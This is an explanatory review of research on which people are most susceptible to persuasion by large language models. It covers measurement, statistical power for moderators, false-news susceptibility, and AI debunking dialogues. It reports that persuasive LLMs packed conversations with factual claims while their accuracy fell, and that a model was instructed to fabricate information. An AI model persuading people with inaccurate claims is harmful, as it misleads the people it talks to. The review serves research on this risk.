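# Which people are most susceptible to AI-generated persuasion, and why

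## What susceptibility means and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can write messages and hold conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Over the past few years, psychologists and political scientists have had LLMs argue with volunteers about immigration, taxes, charities and conspiracy theories. On average, the volunteers' views shift toward the side the LLM argues for. Researchers know much less about which traits and circumstances are associated with larger or smaller shifts, and why.

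AI persuasion is a change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions caused by text that an AI system wrote. Psychologists more often define persuasion by its intention than by its effect. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), for example, defines it as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or behavioural intentions. But the intention behind an LLM's text can be hard to identify, and the text can change a reader's opinion whether or not anyone instructed the model to persuade.

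Susceptibility is how much a persuasive attempt changes a person's opinion, compared with what that person would have thought without it. The comparison is necessary because opinions also change on their own, and people asked the same question twice in ten minutes often give different answers. No study design lets researchers observe one person's susceptibility directly, because the same person can't both have a conversation and not have it. Researchers can instead estimate the average susceptibility of a group, such as people over 65 or people who distrust AI. A moderator is a trait or circumstance, measured before exposure, on which the size of the persuasive effect depends.

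### Attitudes, false beliefs and actions

The word "susceptible" covers at least three different outcomes, and the same person need not score high on all of them.

An attitude is a position for or against something, such as a higher fuel tax. Attitudes aren't correct or incorrect, so changing one is not a sign of gullibility. Someone who warms to the tax after hearing a good argument for it is susceptible only in the technical sense that their attitude changed.

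Coming to believe something false is different from being persuaded, because it also depends on whether the claim is true. A person who gives up a conspiracy theory after talking to an LLM has been persuaded too. Still, people seem poorly equipped to be persuaded only by what is true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the claims that AI and human persuaders made. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with a listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

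Researchers also measure susceptibility by whether people act on a request. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs urge 14,779 UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and an email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a control conversation on a neutral topic.

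The versions of the AI that changed attitudes more did not reliably win more signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. This last analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense, because opponents have an opinion to change, while supporters who have not yet signed only need prompting to act. A ranking of people by susceptibility could therefore reverse when the outcome measured is action instead of opinion.

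Requests for money are a stricter test. In MakeMePay, a scenario used by OpenAI, a model tries to persuade its conversation partner to make a payment. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested human participants in this scenario, and 32.4% of the control group, who had received no training in how LLMs work, paid. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% for GPT-4o when another AI played the target, so simulated targets are a poor substitute for real people. These compliance rates also equal the effect of persuasion only if nobody would have paid without it.

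### The average effect

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), is the natural baseline for attitudes. Its three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 76,977 participations in its sample came from 42,357 UK adults, many of whom took part more than once.

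Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. The statements came from a politically balanced set of 707. In the main treatment, participants then chatted for two to ten turns with one of 19 LLMs, which was instructed to persuade them of a given stance. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again. Because they were randomly assigned to either a persuasive conversation or a control group without one, the difference between the two groups' mean final ratings estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the conversation itself changed ratings on average.

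In the average condition, that effect was 9.4 percentage points overall and 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. When the researchers selected the combinations of model, prompt and training that should persuade best, these figures rose to 15.9 and 26.1. The typical conversation lasted nine minutes.

Conversations with AI moved opinion about 50% more than static messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

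How persuasive a conversation was depended mostly on how many factual claims it contained. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing" (drawing out the other person's views at length before arguing). Supplying facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals and deep canvassing both did worse than the bare instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the density of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. The researchers randomised the strategies but not the claims themselves, so the link with the number of claims is a correlation, although it recurred whether the extra claims came from prompting or from training.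 Adapting the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point.

A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the information strategy and fewer than ten under the others, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccuracy does not seem to have been what persuaded people, since explicitly instructing another model to fabricate information did not make it detectably more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that by June 2026 LLMs were more persuasive than expert humans, including world-champion debaters, in text conversations.

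### Reception and acceptance

If claims do most of the work, they can do it only in a person who takes them in. The psychologist William McGuire built a theory of persuasion around this point in the 1960s, and the political scientist John Zaller carried it over to public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In their account persuasion takes two steps. The first is reception: a person must meet a message and take it in. The second is acceptance: the person must then yield to it. Failure at either step leaves the opinion where it was, so the probabilities multiply:

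P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance, given reception)

A trait that helps with one step and hinders the other has an odd effect on the product. Political knowledge is the standard example. People who know a lot about politics receive more because they follow the news, sit through arguments and understand them. But they accept less of what they receive, because they have more counterarguments and can tell when a claim conflicts with what they already think. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect.

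| Political knowledge | Reception | Acceptance, given reception | Chance of change | Chance of change if reception is 0.9 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

People with moderate knowledge change their minds most, because they hear enough to be affected but know too little to resist. In a simple model where knowledge k runs from 0 to 1, the chance of receiving a message is k and the chance of accepting it once received is 1 − k. The chance of changing one's mind is then k(1 − k), which is zero at both ends and highest at k = 1/2.

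The last column is closer to an AI persuasion experiment. Participants are paid to read and answer what the model writes, which raises reception for everybody, so the remaining differences are mostly in acceptance. The hump becomes a slope, with the least knowledgeable people moving most. Contests between AI and human persuaders show a hint of this slope. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over the humans was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge of the issue and 5.4 points at the 75th. The difference is small, and the AI's lead over humans is not quite the same as its total effect. In everyday life, where nobody pays people to listen, reception becomes uneven again and the ranking of who moves most could change.

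The account's weakness is that it fits too many possible results. Different pairs of curves for reception and acceptance can produce a rising line, a falling line or a hump, so a researcher who sees only the final change of opinion can nearly always find a pair to match it. The theory becomes testable when an experiment measures reception separately, for instance with a short quiz on what the AI argued. Even without that test, the account is useful in practice because it shows how a trait can strongly affect both reception and acceptance yet have no overall relation to persuasion.

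### How researchers test a moderator

Suppose an experiment has randomly given half its participants a persuasive conversation, and suppose everyone answered a ten-question quiz on politics beforehand. The usual way to ask whether knowledge moderates the effect is a regression of this form:

final attitude = a + b·Treatment + c·Knowledge + d·(Treatment × Knowledge) + e·(initial attitude) + error

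Treatment is 1 for the persuasion group and 0 for the control group. The effect of the conversation on a person with a given quiz score is then b + d·Knowledge. The coefficient d, called the interaction, is the amount by which the treatment effect changes for each additional point of the moderator. If b is 12 and d is −0.5, the conversation moves somebody who scored zero by 12 points and somebody who scored ten by 7. The equation includes the initial attitude because it predicts the final one well enough to make the other estimates more precise.

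The coefficient c measures how opinions differ between more and less knowledgeable people who had no persuasive conversation. It does not measure susceptibility, though the two are easily confused. The coefficient b is the effect of the conversation on a person with a score of zero, who may not exist in the sample. It is the effect on the average person only if the researcher first subtracts the mean score from each person's score.

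An equation like this also fits a straight line. For the hump in the table, where the low and high groups have the same chance of change, the estimated interaction would be about zero, and a hasty reader would conclude that knowledge makes no difference. Adding a squared term or comparing thirds of the sample would reveal the hump, but few AI persuasion studies are large enough to estimate either well.

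Even a well-estimated interaction does not show that the trait causes the susceptibility, because the conversations were randomly assigned but the traits were not. If older people changed their views less, the reason might be age itself, less experience with chatbots, or firmer opinions. Unlike a leaflet, which is the same for every reader, a conversation also depends on what the participant says. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist soon steers the exchange toward civility, while the troll answers with an insult, so they have quite different conversations in the same experimental condition. Without further assumptions, randomisation identifies only the effect of being assigned to the chatbot. When one group changes its views more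 than another, its members may be easier to convince, or they may have asked questions that drew better arguments out of the model.

### Why interactions need large samples

An experiment large enough to show that a conversation persuades people is usually far too small to show which people it persuades more. In a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman estimated that showing the second takes sixteen times as many participants.

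The argument starts from the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. It depends on the number of participants, N, and on the standard deviation (SD) of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, written σ. The average effect is a difference between two group means with N/2 people behind each, and its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

To compare, say, men with women, one needs the treatment effect among women minus the treatment effect among men. That is a difference between two differences, built from four means with N/4 people behind each:

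√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The estimate of the interaction is therefore twice as noisy as the estimate of the average effect. The interaction is also likely to be smaller than the average effect. Gelman assumes it is half as large, so an average effect of 9.4 points would mean about 7 points in one group and 12 in the other. With half the effect and twice the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as large. Because this ratio grows with the square root of the sample size, matching the ratio for the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

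An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors in size to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. If σ is 20 points after the regression adjusts for initial attitudes, detecting an average effect of 9.4 points with that probability takes roughly 140 people. Detecting a difference of 4.7 points between the effects in two equal groups takes about 2,270. Many moderators could well change the effect by only a single point, and detecting a difference that small would take some 50,000.

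Small studies often miss such differences and exaggerate the ones they detect. The experiment with 140 people has only about a 10% chance of detecting the 4.7-point difference between the groups. Its estimate can reach statistical significance only if chance has inflated it, and the significant estimates average about 16 points, more than three times the true difference. A literature made up of many small experiments, in which significant interactions are reported in the abstract and the others are left in the appendix, will accumulate moderators whose large effects later shrink or disappear.

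The sixteen-fold figure is a rule of thumb for one situation. Gelman's follow-up, also titled *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), gives the exceptions. If the effect is 30 in one group and 10 in the other, the interaction is as large as the average effect, and four times the sample is enough. If one group does not respond at all, the interaction is twice the average effect and no extra participants are needed. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* makes the same point with twelve shapes of interaction, from effects that weaken in one group to effects that reverse. Studies of AI persuasion seem to need the larger samples, because moderators mostly change the size of the AI's advantage over human persuaders. That advantage was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

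A common mistake is to test the effect separately in each group instead of testing the difference between them. A researcher finds a significant effect among women but not among men, and reports that women are more susceptible. The methods blog Data Colada lists this among the reasons why so many underpowered interaction studies appear to succeed. Suppose the effect is 9 points among women and 6 among men, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of nearly 6, which is not evidence that women are more susceptible.

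### Traps in the measurement

Even a large sample can't correct for a badly built comparison. For example, someone who already agrees with a statement at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points, however persuadable they are, so any trait associated with high initial agreement will look like a source of resistance. This is called a ceiling effect, and the equivalent at the bottom of the scale, when an AI is trying to lower a belief, is a floor effect. In the contests with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gap may reflect a lack of room to move up the scale. The 2025 experiments reduced the problem, at least for their first ten statements, by using statements with moderate public support. In the petition study, however, where attitudes moved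 among non-supporters and signing moved among supporters, Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the scale had produced the contrast and concluded that it had not.

Extreme answers also tend to move back toward the middle when people are asked again, which is called regression to the mean. A rating reflects both conviction and chance, and chance has, on average, pushed very high ratings upward. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested dialogues in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory that the person believes. The study kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above out of 100, so the sample leaned high. In the second experiment, a control group talked to the AI about firefighters, American medicine, or cats and dogs, and its belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by 1.4 points. Belief in the debunking group fell by 14.6 points, so regression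 was a small part of the total. It can distort moderator analyses more, such as comparisons of strong and weak believers. The strongest believers' ratings tend to fall most from regression alone, so a study without a control group could easily report that they are the most persuadable.

Asking people whether a message persuaded them is easier than measuring their opinion twice, and some studies do only that. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings of perceived effectiveness may overstate real persuasion, partly because people give the answer they think is expected. Perceptions and actual persuasion can also diverge. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on conversations about charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic it seemed, but did not consistently change donations. This is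 a problem for research on susceptibility because people who like AI will probably rate its messages highly whether or not they change their minds, and the resulting correlation can make liking AI look like a moderator of persuasion even if it isn't one.

The timing of the questionnaire also matters. If researchers ask about trust in AI after the conversation, people whom the AI has just convinced may report more trust because it convinced them. Asking beforehand avoids this problem. Costello and colleagues faced a version of it when they tested actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to look for evidence against one's own views and revise them. Their data on the trait came from an earlier experiment whose participants filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the dialogue, so people who had changed their minds might since have come to see themselves as open-minded. The treatment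 and control groups scored alike on the trait, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a conversation could raise some people's scores and lower others'.

The last problem is the number of possible moderators. Surveys collect age, sex, education, income, religion, party and a dozen attitudes, and researchers can test any of them. At the usual threshold, one test in twenty comes out significant when there is no real effect. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 moderators of the AI's lead over humans and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among significant results. The two that remained significant were initial attitude, which may reflect a ceiling effect, and knowledge of the issue. Researchers who choose their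 subgroups after seeing the data run a larger risk of false findings, because nobody can count the tests they might have run.

In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the debunking AI reduced women's belief in their conspiracy theories by 8.3 points more than men's (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 13.9, p = .003). The average effect was about 13 points, which implies reductions of roughly 17 points for women and 8 for men. The difference did not appear in the paper's first experiment (p = .909) or in either of the two experiments the same researchers published in 2024 (p = .959 and p = .625). The null result from the paper's first experiment is the weakest of the three, because that experiment had no control group and could only test whether women's ratings fell further than men's. The two 2024 experiments had control groups and roughly 2,000 participants between them, compared with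 about 540 in the comparison that produced the difference.

A stricter significance threshold might not have ruled out this result. The crudest correction, multiplying the p-value by the number of tests, gives .03 for ten tests, which is still significant. The width of the interval was a better reason for doubt. It implies a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a sex difference only if the true difference was about 8 points, more than half of the average effect. Any significant estimate would be large, even if the true difference was small. Chance is a more likely explanation than the change from GPT-4 in the first experiment to GPT-5.2 in the second. The newer model may argue in a way that works better on women, but nobody had predicted that, and three other experiments found no sex difference.

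## Who believes false news, and whether the same people yield to AI

Most experiments on AI persuasion are too small to show which traits make people more susceptible. Research on false news is older and has far more data, so it can suggest which traits to examine. Participants in these studies see real and fabricated headlines one at a time, often laid out like Facebook posts, and judge whether each is true. Some people believe many more of the fabricated headlines than others do. Those people might also yield more to an LLM, but the two tasks differ enough that they might instead yield less.

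### Discrimination and response bias

Someone who calls a false headline true may be unable to tell it from a true one, or may be inclined to call most things true. Signal detection theory separates the two. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of true headlines that a person judges true, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of false headlines that the same person judges true. Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) are then

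d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Someone who accepts true and false headlines equally often has a d′ of zero. A positive c means a tendency to answer "false", and a negative c a tendency to answer "true". Three invented readers show the difference:

| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
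|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able but trusting | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Able but sceptical | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The first two readers both believe half of the false headlines. Advice to be more sceptical would make the first reader like the third, who believes fewer false headlines but also fewer true ones. It would not help the guesser tell true headlines from false ones.

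Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, had 274 Americans each judge 80 political headlines. The average hit rate was 0.46 and the average false-alarm rate 0.28, which gives d′ = −0.10 + 0.58 = 0.48 and c = −½ × (−0.10 − 0.58) = 0.34. These participants rejected more than half of the true headlines, so they were not gullible in the everyday sense. A second sample of 222 people, mostly British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines and did better, with a hit rate of 0.66 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24 (d′ = 1.12, c = 0.15).

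A Democrat may accept headlines that favour Democrats more readily than headlines that favour Republicans, whether or not they are true. That person has a different c for each kind of headline, and the difference between the two values is their myside bias.

### What the pooled data show

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 US experiments, in which 11,561 participants made 256,337 judgments about whether headlines were true or false. Participants were right 68% of the time, about equally often for true and false headlines. The estimates below hold the other factors constant, except that those for familiarity come from a separate analysis of six experiments.

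| Factor | Difference in discrimination (d′) | Difference in tendency to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| More analytical thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Republican, compared with Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Headline agrees with reader's politics | No clear difference | +0.29 |
| More education | No clear difference | +0.10 |
| Female, compared with male | No clear difference | −0.07 |
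| Headline seems familiar | No clear difference | +1.03 |

The average d′ was 1.19. For thinking, age, education and political agreement, the figures compare values two standard deviations apart. For a reader with no bias toward judging news true or false, that means roughly 67% versus 78% correct for analytical thinking, and 69% versus 75% for age. These differences are real, but neither trait is enough to identify believers in false news with much confidence.

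Analytical thinking here means a score on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the answer that comes to mind is ten.

Surprisingly, people with more schooling were no better at telling true news from false, and were slightly more likely to believe both. But this comparison was between people with the same reflection score, so it excludes any benefit education has by making people more reflective. The interval for education, from 0.00 to 0.13, is also consistent with a small advantage.

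Familiarity was associated with the largest difference in the table, but only in readiness to believe headlines. Sultan and colleagues point out that headlines that suit a reader's politics may also be ones they have seen before, so familiarity could explain some of what looks like partisanship.

Discrimination also varied with where participants were recruited. Those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, scored 0.60 higher than those from Lucid, a survey panel, a gap nearly as large as the one for analytical thinking. The demographic pattern is less clear outside the United States. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia* (2026), a research review, found no demographic profile that consistently identified susceptible people.

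### Why older people judge well and share badly

Older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones, contrary to the stereotype that older people are gullible. They were also more cautious about judging headlines true, so their advantage was largest on false headlines. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* (2020) found older people less susceptible in Ireland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, but more susceptible in Mexico. More recently, PsyPost reported on a large multi-country study in which Generation Z did worse than older generations.

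Yet older Americans were far more likely than younger ones to visit fake news websites or share their articles during the 2016 election campaign, as Pennycook and Rand (2021) point out in *The Psychology of Fake News*. The two findings can both be true because people in the headline task are asked to judge whether a claim is accurate, while someone scrolling through a feed may share something funny or infuriating without considering whether it is true.

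Some evidence for this explanation comes from accuracy prompts, which are short messages or exercises that get people to think about accuracy before they decide what to share. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022), also by Pennycook and Rand, reports that across twenty experiments the prompts widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines by 72%. The effect was larger among older people, as one would expect if they can tell true headlines from false ones but often don't check.

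Selection bias could produce the same paradox. Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who take part in online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age. The heaviest sharers of false news may not sign up for experiments, and more headline studies that recruit from the same websites would not reveal that.

### Lack of reflection or partisan motivation

Psychologists disagree about why people believe false news. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that the main cause is a failure to think. For *Lazy, not biased* (2019), they gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 3,446 online workers and found that those with higher scores believed fewer false headlines, including headlines that suited their own politics. A rival theory had predicted the reverse, because it holds that clever partisans use their reasoning to defend what their side wants to believe.

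In Pennycook and Rand's 2021 review, which pooled 14 studies, the gap in discernment between more and less reflective people was about twice the gap between politically agreeable and disagreeable headlines. People were slightly better at judging the agreeable ones, and they typically believed true headlines that favoured the other party more than false headlines that favoured their own. Pennycook and Rand also cite experiments in which making people deliberate lowered belief in false headlines but not in true ones, which is stronger evidence than a correlation with a test score. The second half of their account is inattention, which they use mostly to explain why people share false news.

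Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and Jay Van Bavel accept that reasoning matters but think this account leaves out too much, because people also want to believe what their party believes and to be liked by its members. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues tested 2,622 Americans on a standardised set of 20 headlines in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (2022). Scores for telling true headlines from false ones correlated with actively open-minded thinking (0.43), conservatism (−0.34) and numeracy (0.25), but only weakly with cognitive reflection (0.15).

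That result favours the partisan account if a low score on the open-mindedness questionnaire is a sign of myside bias, as Roozenbeek and colleagues take it to be. But Pennycook and Rand can claim the same questionnaire as a measure of reflectiveness. Hubeny and colleagues later measured myside bias directly, from people's answers, and found that open-minded people had no less of it but were better at telling true from false (r = 0.28 and 0.37 in the two samples). This counts against Roozenbeek and colleagues' reading, at least for beliefs as strongly held as those about parties and vaccines. The correlation with conservatism also has more than one explanation, because conservatives and liberals get their news from different places and so start with different beliefs about what is plausible.

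Pennycook and Rand turn that last point into a general objection. A reader who has only ever heard that a politician is honest can reasonably doubt a report of corruption without being loyal to the politician. To show that motivation matters, an experiment has to change the reader's motive without changing what the reader knows.

In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, offered some participants up to a dollar for judging 16 headlines correctly. In the first experiment, the payment reduced partisan bias, the number of agreeable headlines accepted minus the number of disagreeable ones, from 1.91 to 1.31. Participants offered the bonus accepted 52% of the true headlines that favoured the other party, while those not offered it accepted 38%. The payment gave participants no new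 information about the news, so ignorance alone can't explain why the group without a bonus rejected so many of these true headlines.

However, payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines. This suggests that partisan motivation makes people disbelieve accurate news from the other side rather than believe false news. Paid participants also spent slightly longer on each headline, so some of the improvement may have come from effort, as Pennycook and Rand would expect. The paper reports that payment closed 52% of the gap between conservatives and liberals, but that figure comes from comparing paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Payment helped liberals too, so the gap between the two paid groups would have closed by less.

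The two camps then jointly analyzed a narrower question, whether accuracy prompts work on Republicans. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) drew on 21 studies and 27,828 participants. The prompts improved the quality of what Republicans shared in all 70 versions of the analysis. The researchers found a significant difference between the parties in half of the versions where they tested for one, so the results partly supported both camps.

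Later work suggests that the two accounts explain different parts of the problem. In the meta-analysis, reflection was the strongest predictor of discrimination (the ability to tell true from false), while agreement with the reader's politics changed only the readiness to believe. Hubeny and colleagues compared 15 traits with discrimination, general response bias (how readily people believe claims overall) and myside bias (how much more readily they believe claims that suit their own side). Reflection, open-mindedness, a conspiratorial outlook and a tendency to find profundity in random sentences were all reliably associated with discrimination. No trait was reliably associated with either bias, although both biases helped to predict which false claims people accepted. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (2026) also found only small associations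 between traits and response bias. Personality questionnaires can therefore identify people who are bad at telling true from false, but so far they can't identify people who believe too readily or trust their own side too much.

Motives may also affect when people reflect. *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments in which news that contradicted what readers expected of an outlet made them think harder and reject more inaccurate statements. If so, partisans reason lazily mainly when the expected source takes the expected line.

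### From headlines to conversations

A headline comes without an argument, and the reader has a few seconds to compare it with what they already know and perhaps check who published it. An LLM gives reasons, answers objections and can continue for several minutes. In Costello and colleagues' debunking dialogues, participants explained their conspiracy theory in their own words and then had three rounds of chat with an LLM.

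Reflection could make people less likely to believe false news but easier for an AI to persuade with a good argument. A reflective person who sees a bare false headline notices that it is implausible and rejects it. Given a good argument, the same person may think it through and change their mind, while someone less reflective ignores it. Consistent with this, Costello and colleagues found an association between open-minded thinking and giving up a conspiracy theory.

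But in those dialogues the AI argued for the truth. If people who can tell true headlines from false ones can do the same in conversation, they should move a long way when the AI is right and only a little when it is wrong, whereas people who tend to believe claims in general should move in both cases. A person who moves 14 points toward true claims and 4 toward false ones has the same average as a person who moves 9 points toward either, so a study that mixes true and false claims could miss the difference. The first person would look more susceptible than the second in a study where the AI always argues for the truth, and less susceptible in one where it promotes a conspiracy theory. People who are good at spotting false news also probably hold fewer false beliefs for an AI to correct, which further complicates the comparison.

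It is far from certain that people who can tell true news from false can judge an LLM's arguments equally well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an LLM that argued for an assigned answer. The LLM was more persuasive for correct answers than for incorrect ones only when participants had been very confident in their own answer. The researchers had chosen hard questions, on which students in a trial run scored 47% with two options, so participants had little knowledge to check the arguments against. People reading headlines usually have more knowledge to draw on, but many of the subjects people consult an LLM about are ones they know little about.

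In the same experiments, people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, were best at resisting persuasion. This goes against the idea that thoughtful people change their views more in conversation. It is consistent with a representative Italian survey, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic* (2026), which found that people with a higher need for cognition were better at telling real news from fake. However, Jones and colleagues gave their questionnaire after the conversations, which may have affected the answers. Resistance is also a sign of good judgment only if the same people accept correct advice. Someone who never changes their mind, whatever the LLM argues, has a strict threshold for accepting claims and may be no better than anyone else at telling correct advice from incorrect.

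Conversations also remove some of the cues that help people judge headlines, since a claim in a chat often has no outlet's name attached. In the data of Sultan and colleagues, showing the source raised discrimination by 0.44, with a larger gain for Republicans than for Democrats. But a conversation gives people longer to think, and *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022) found that hurrying people makes them worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Any benefit from the extra time probably depends on whether people use it to check the LLM's claims or only to read more of them.

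### The missing study

The direct test would be to give people a headline quiz, have an LLM try to persuade them of something else, and see whether their quiz scores predict how much they are persuaded. No published study seems to have done this. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the false headlines used by Roozenbeek and colleagues, so in a very narrow sense researchers have tested the same people on AI text for years. But a person's response to a made-up headline with no supporting argument is weak evidence of how they would respond to an LLM in conversation.

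Two experiments are more relevant because their participants both judged news items and discussed them with an AI. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), 80 people rated eight headline-image pairs, discussed each with an AI over three rounds, and rated it again. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) used a similar task and found that the conversations corrected beliefs but did not produce lasting improvement in people's ability to judge news on their own.

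Correlating first ratings with later changes in data like these would not settle whether people who believe false news are also more easily persuaded by AI. Eight items are too few to estimate anyone's d′ precisely, and with 80 people a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant. Regression to the mean would also make anyone who happened to rate a false headline too high the first time look both undiscerning and easily persuaded. In the later experiment, the AI was instructed to bring people's beliefs into line with the truth, so the results cannot show who would have resisted a falsehood.

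A proper test would use unrelated topics for the quiz and the conversation, and would randomly assign the LLM to argue for a true or a false claim, with a control group for each. It would also need thousands of participants, as any test of an interaction does. The choice of belief also matters. *Differential Associations of Authoritarian Submission and Traditionalism with Fake-News Detection* (2026), a study of two Romanian samples, treats headline discernment as a test of performance and belief in conspiracies as an attitude about how power works, and calls them related but not interchangeable. A low headline score might therefore predict how people respond to AI about news claims or about conspiracies, but not both.

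Demographic comparisons are the nearest substitute for now. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,265 people rated true and false political statements around the 2024 US election. Participants then saw other people's answers, which in the treatment group included an accurate message that an LLM had adapted to the reader. On a five-point scale, beliefs moved toward the truth by 0.35 points with the LLM's message and by 0.10 without it. Proma and colleagues found no difference in this effect between demographic groups.

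Taken at face value, this means that the groups who do badly on headlines are no harder or easier for an accurate AI to correct than other people, but the experiment could easily have missed an age gap as modest as the one in the headline data. Given the spread of answers, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equally sized groups only if the difference was at least about 0.15 points, or 60% of the average effect.

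## Strong prior beliefs and conspiracy theories

People who are already committed to a belief ought to be the hardest to persuade, because they have more to give up, have usually heard the obvious objections, and may have friends who agree with them. Psychologists often use conspiracy theories as an example. According to one common account, these theories meet psychological needs, such as certainty or a sense of control, so believers protect them by ignoring evidence against them.

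*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) proposed the simpler explanation that earlier corrections may not have been good enough. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who both think the US government planned the 11 September 2001 attacks may rely on quite different evidence. A leaflet writer has to guess which evidence matters to the reader, whereas an LLM can respond to whatever the believer brings up.

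### A debunking dialogue, step by step

In the experiment, each participant first names a conspiracy theory they find credible, explains why, and describes the evidence or experiences that convinced them. An LLM condenses the answer into a single statement, and the participant rates their confidence that it is true on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers count participants who answer 50 or above as believers and exclude the rest from the analysis.

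The participant then discusses either the theory or an unrelated subject, assigned at random. In the debunking group, the LLM receives the theory, the participant's reasons and rating, and an instruction to talk the participant out of the belief. The participant's written reasons are the opening message, so the LLM's first reply addresses them. In one conversation about the moon landings, the LLM explained that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, the participant rates the same statement again.

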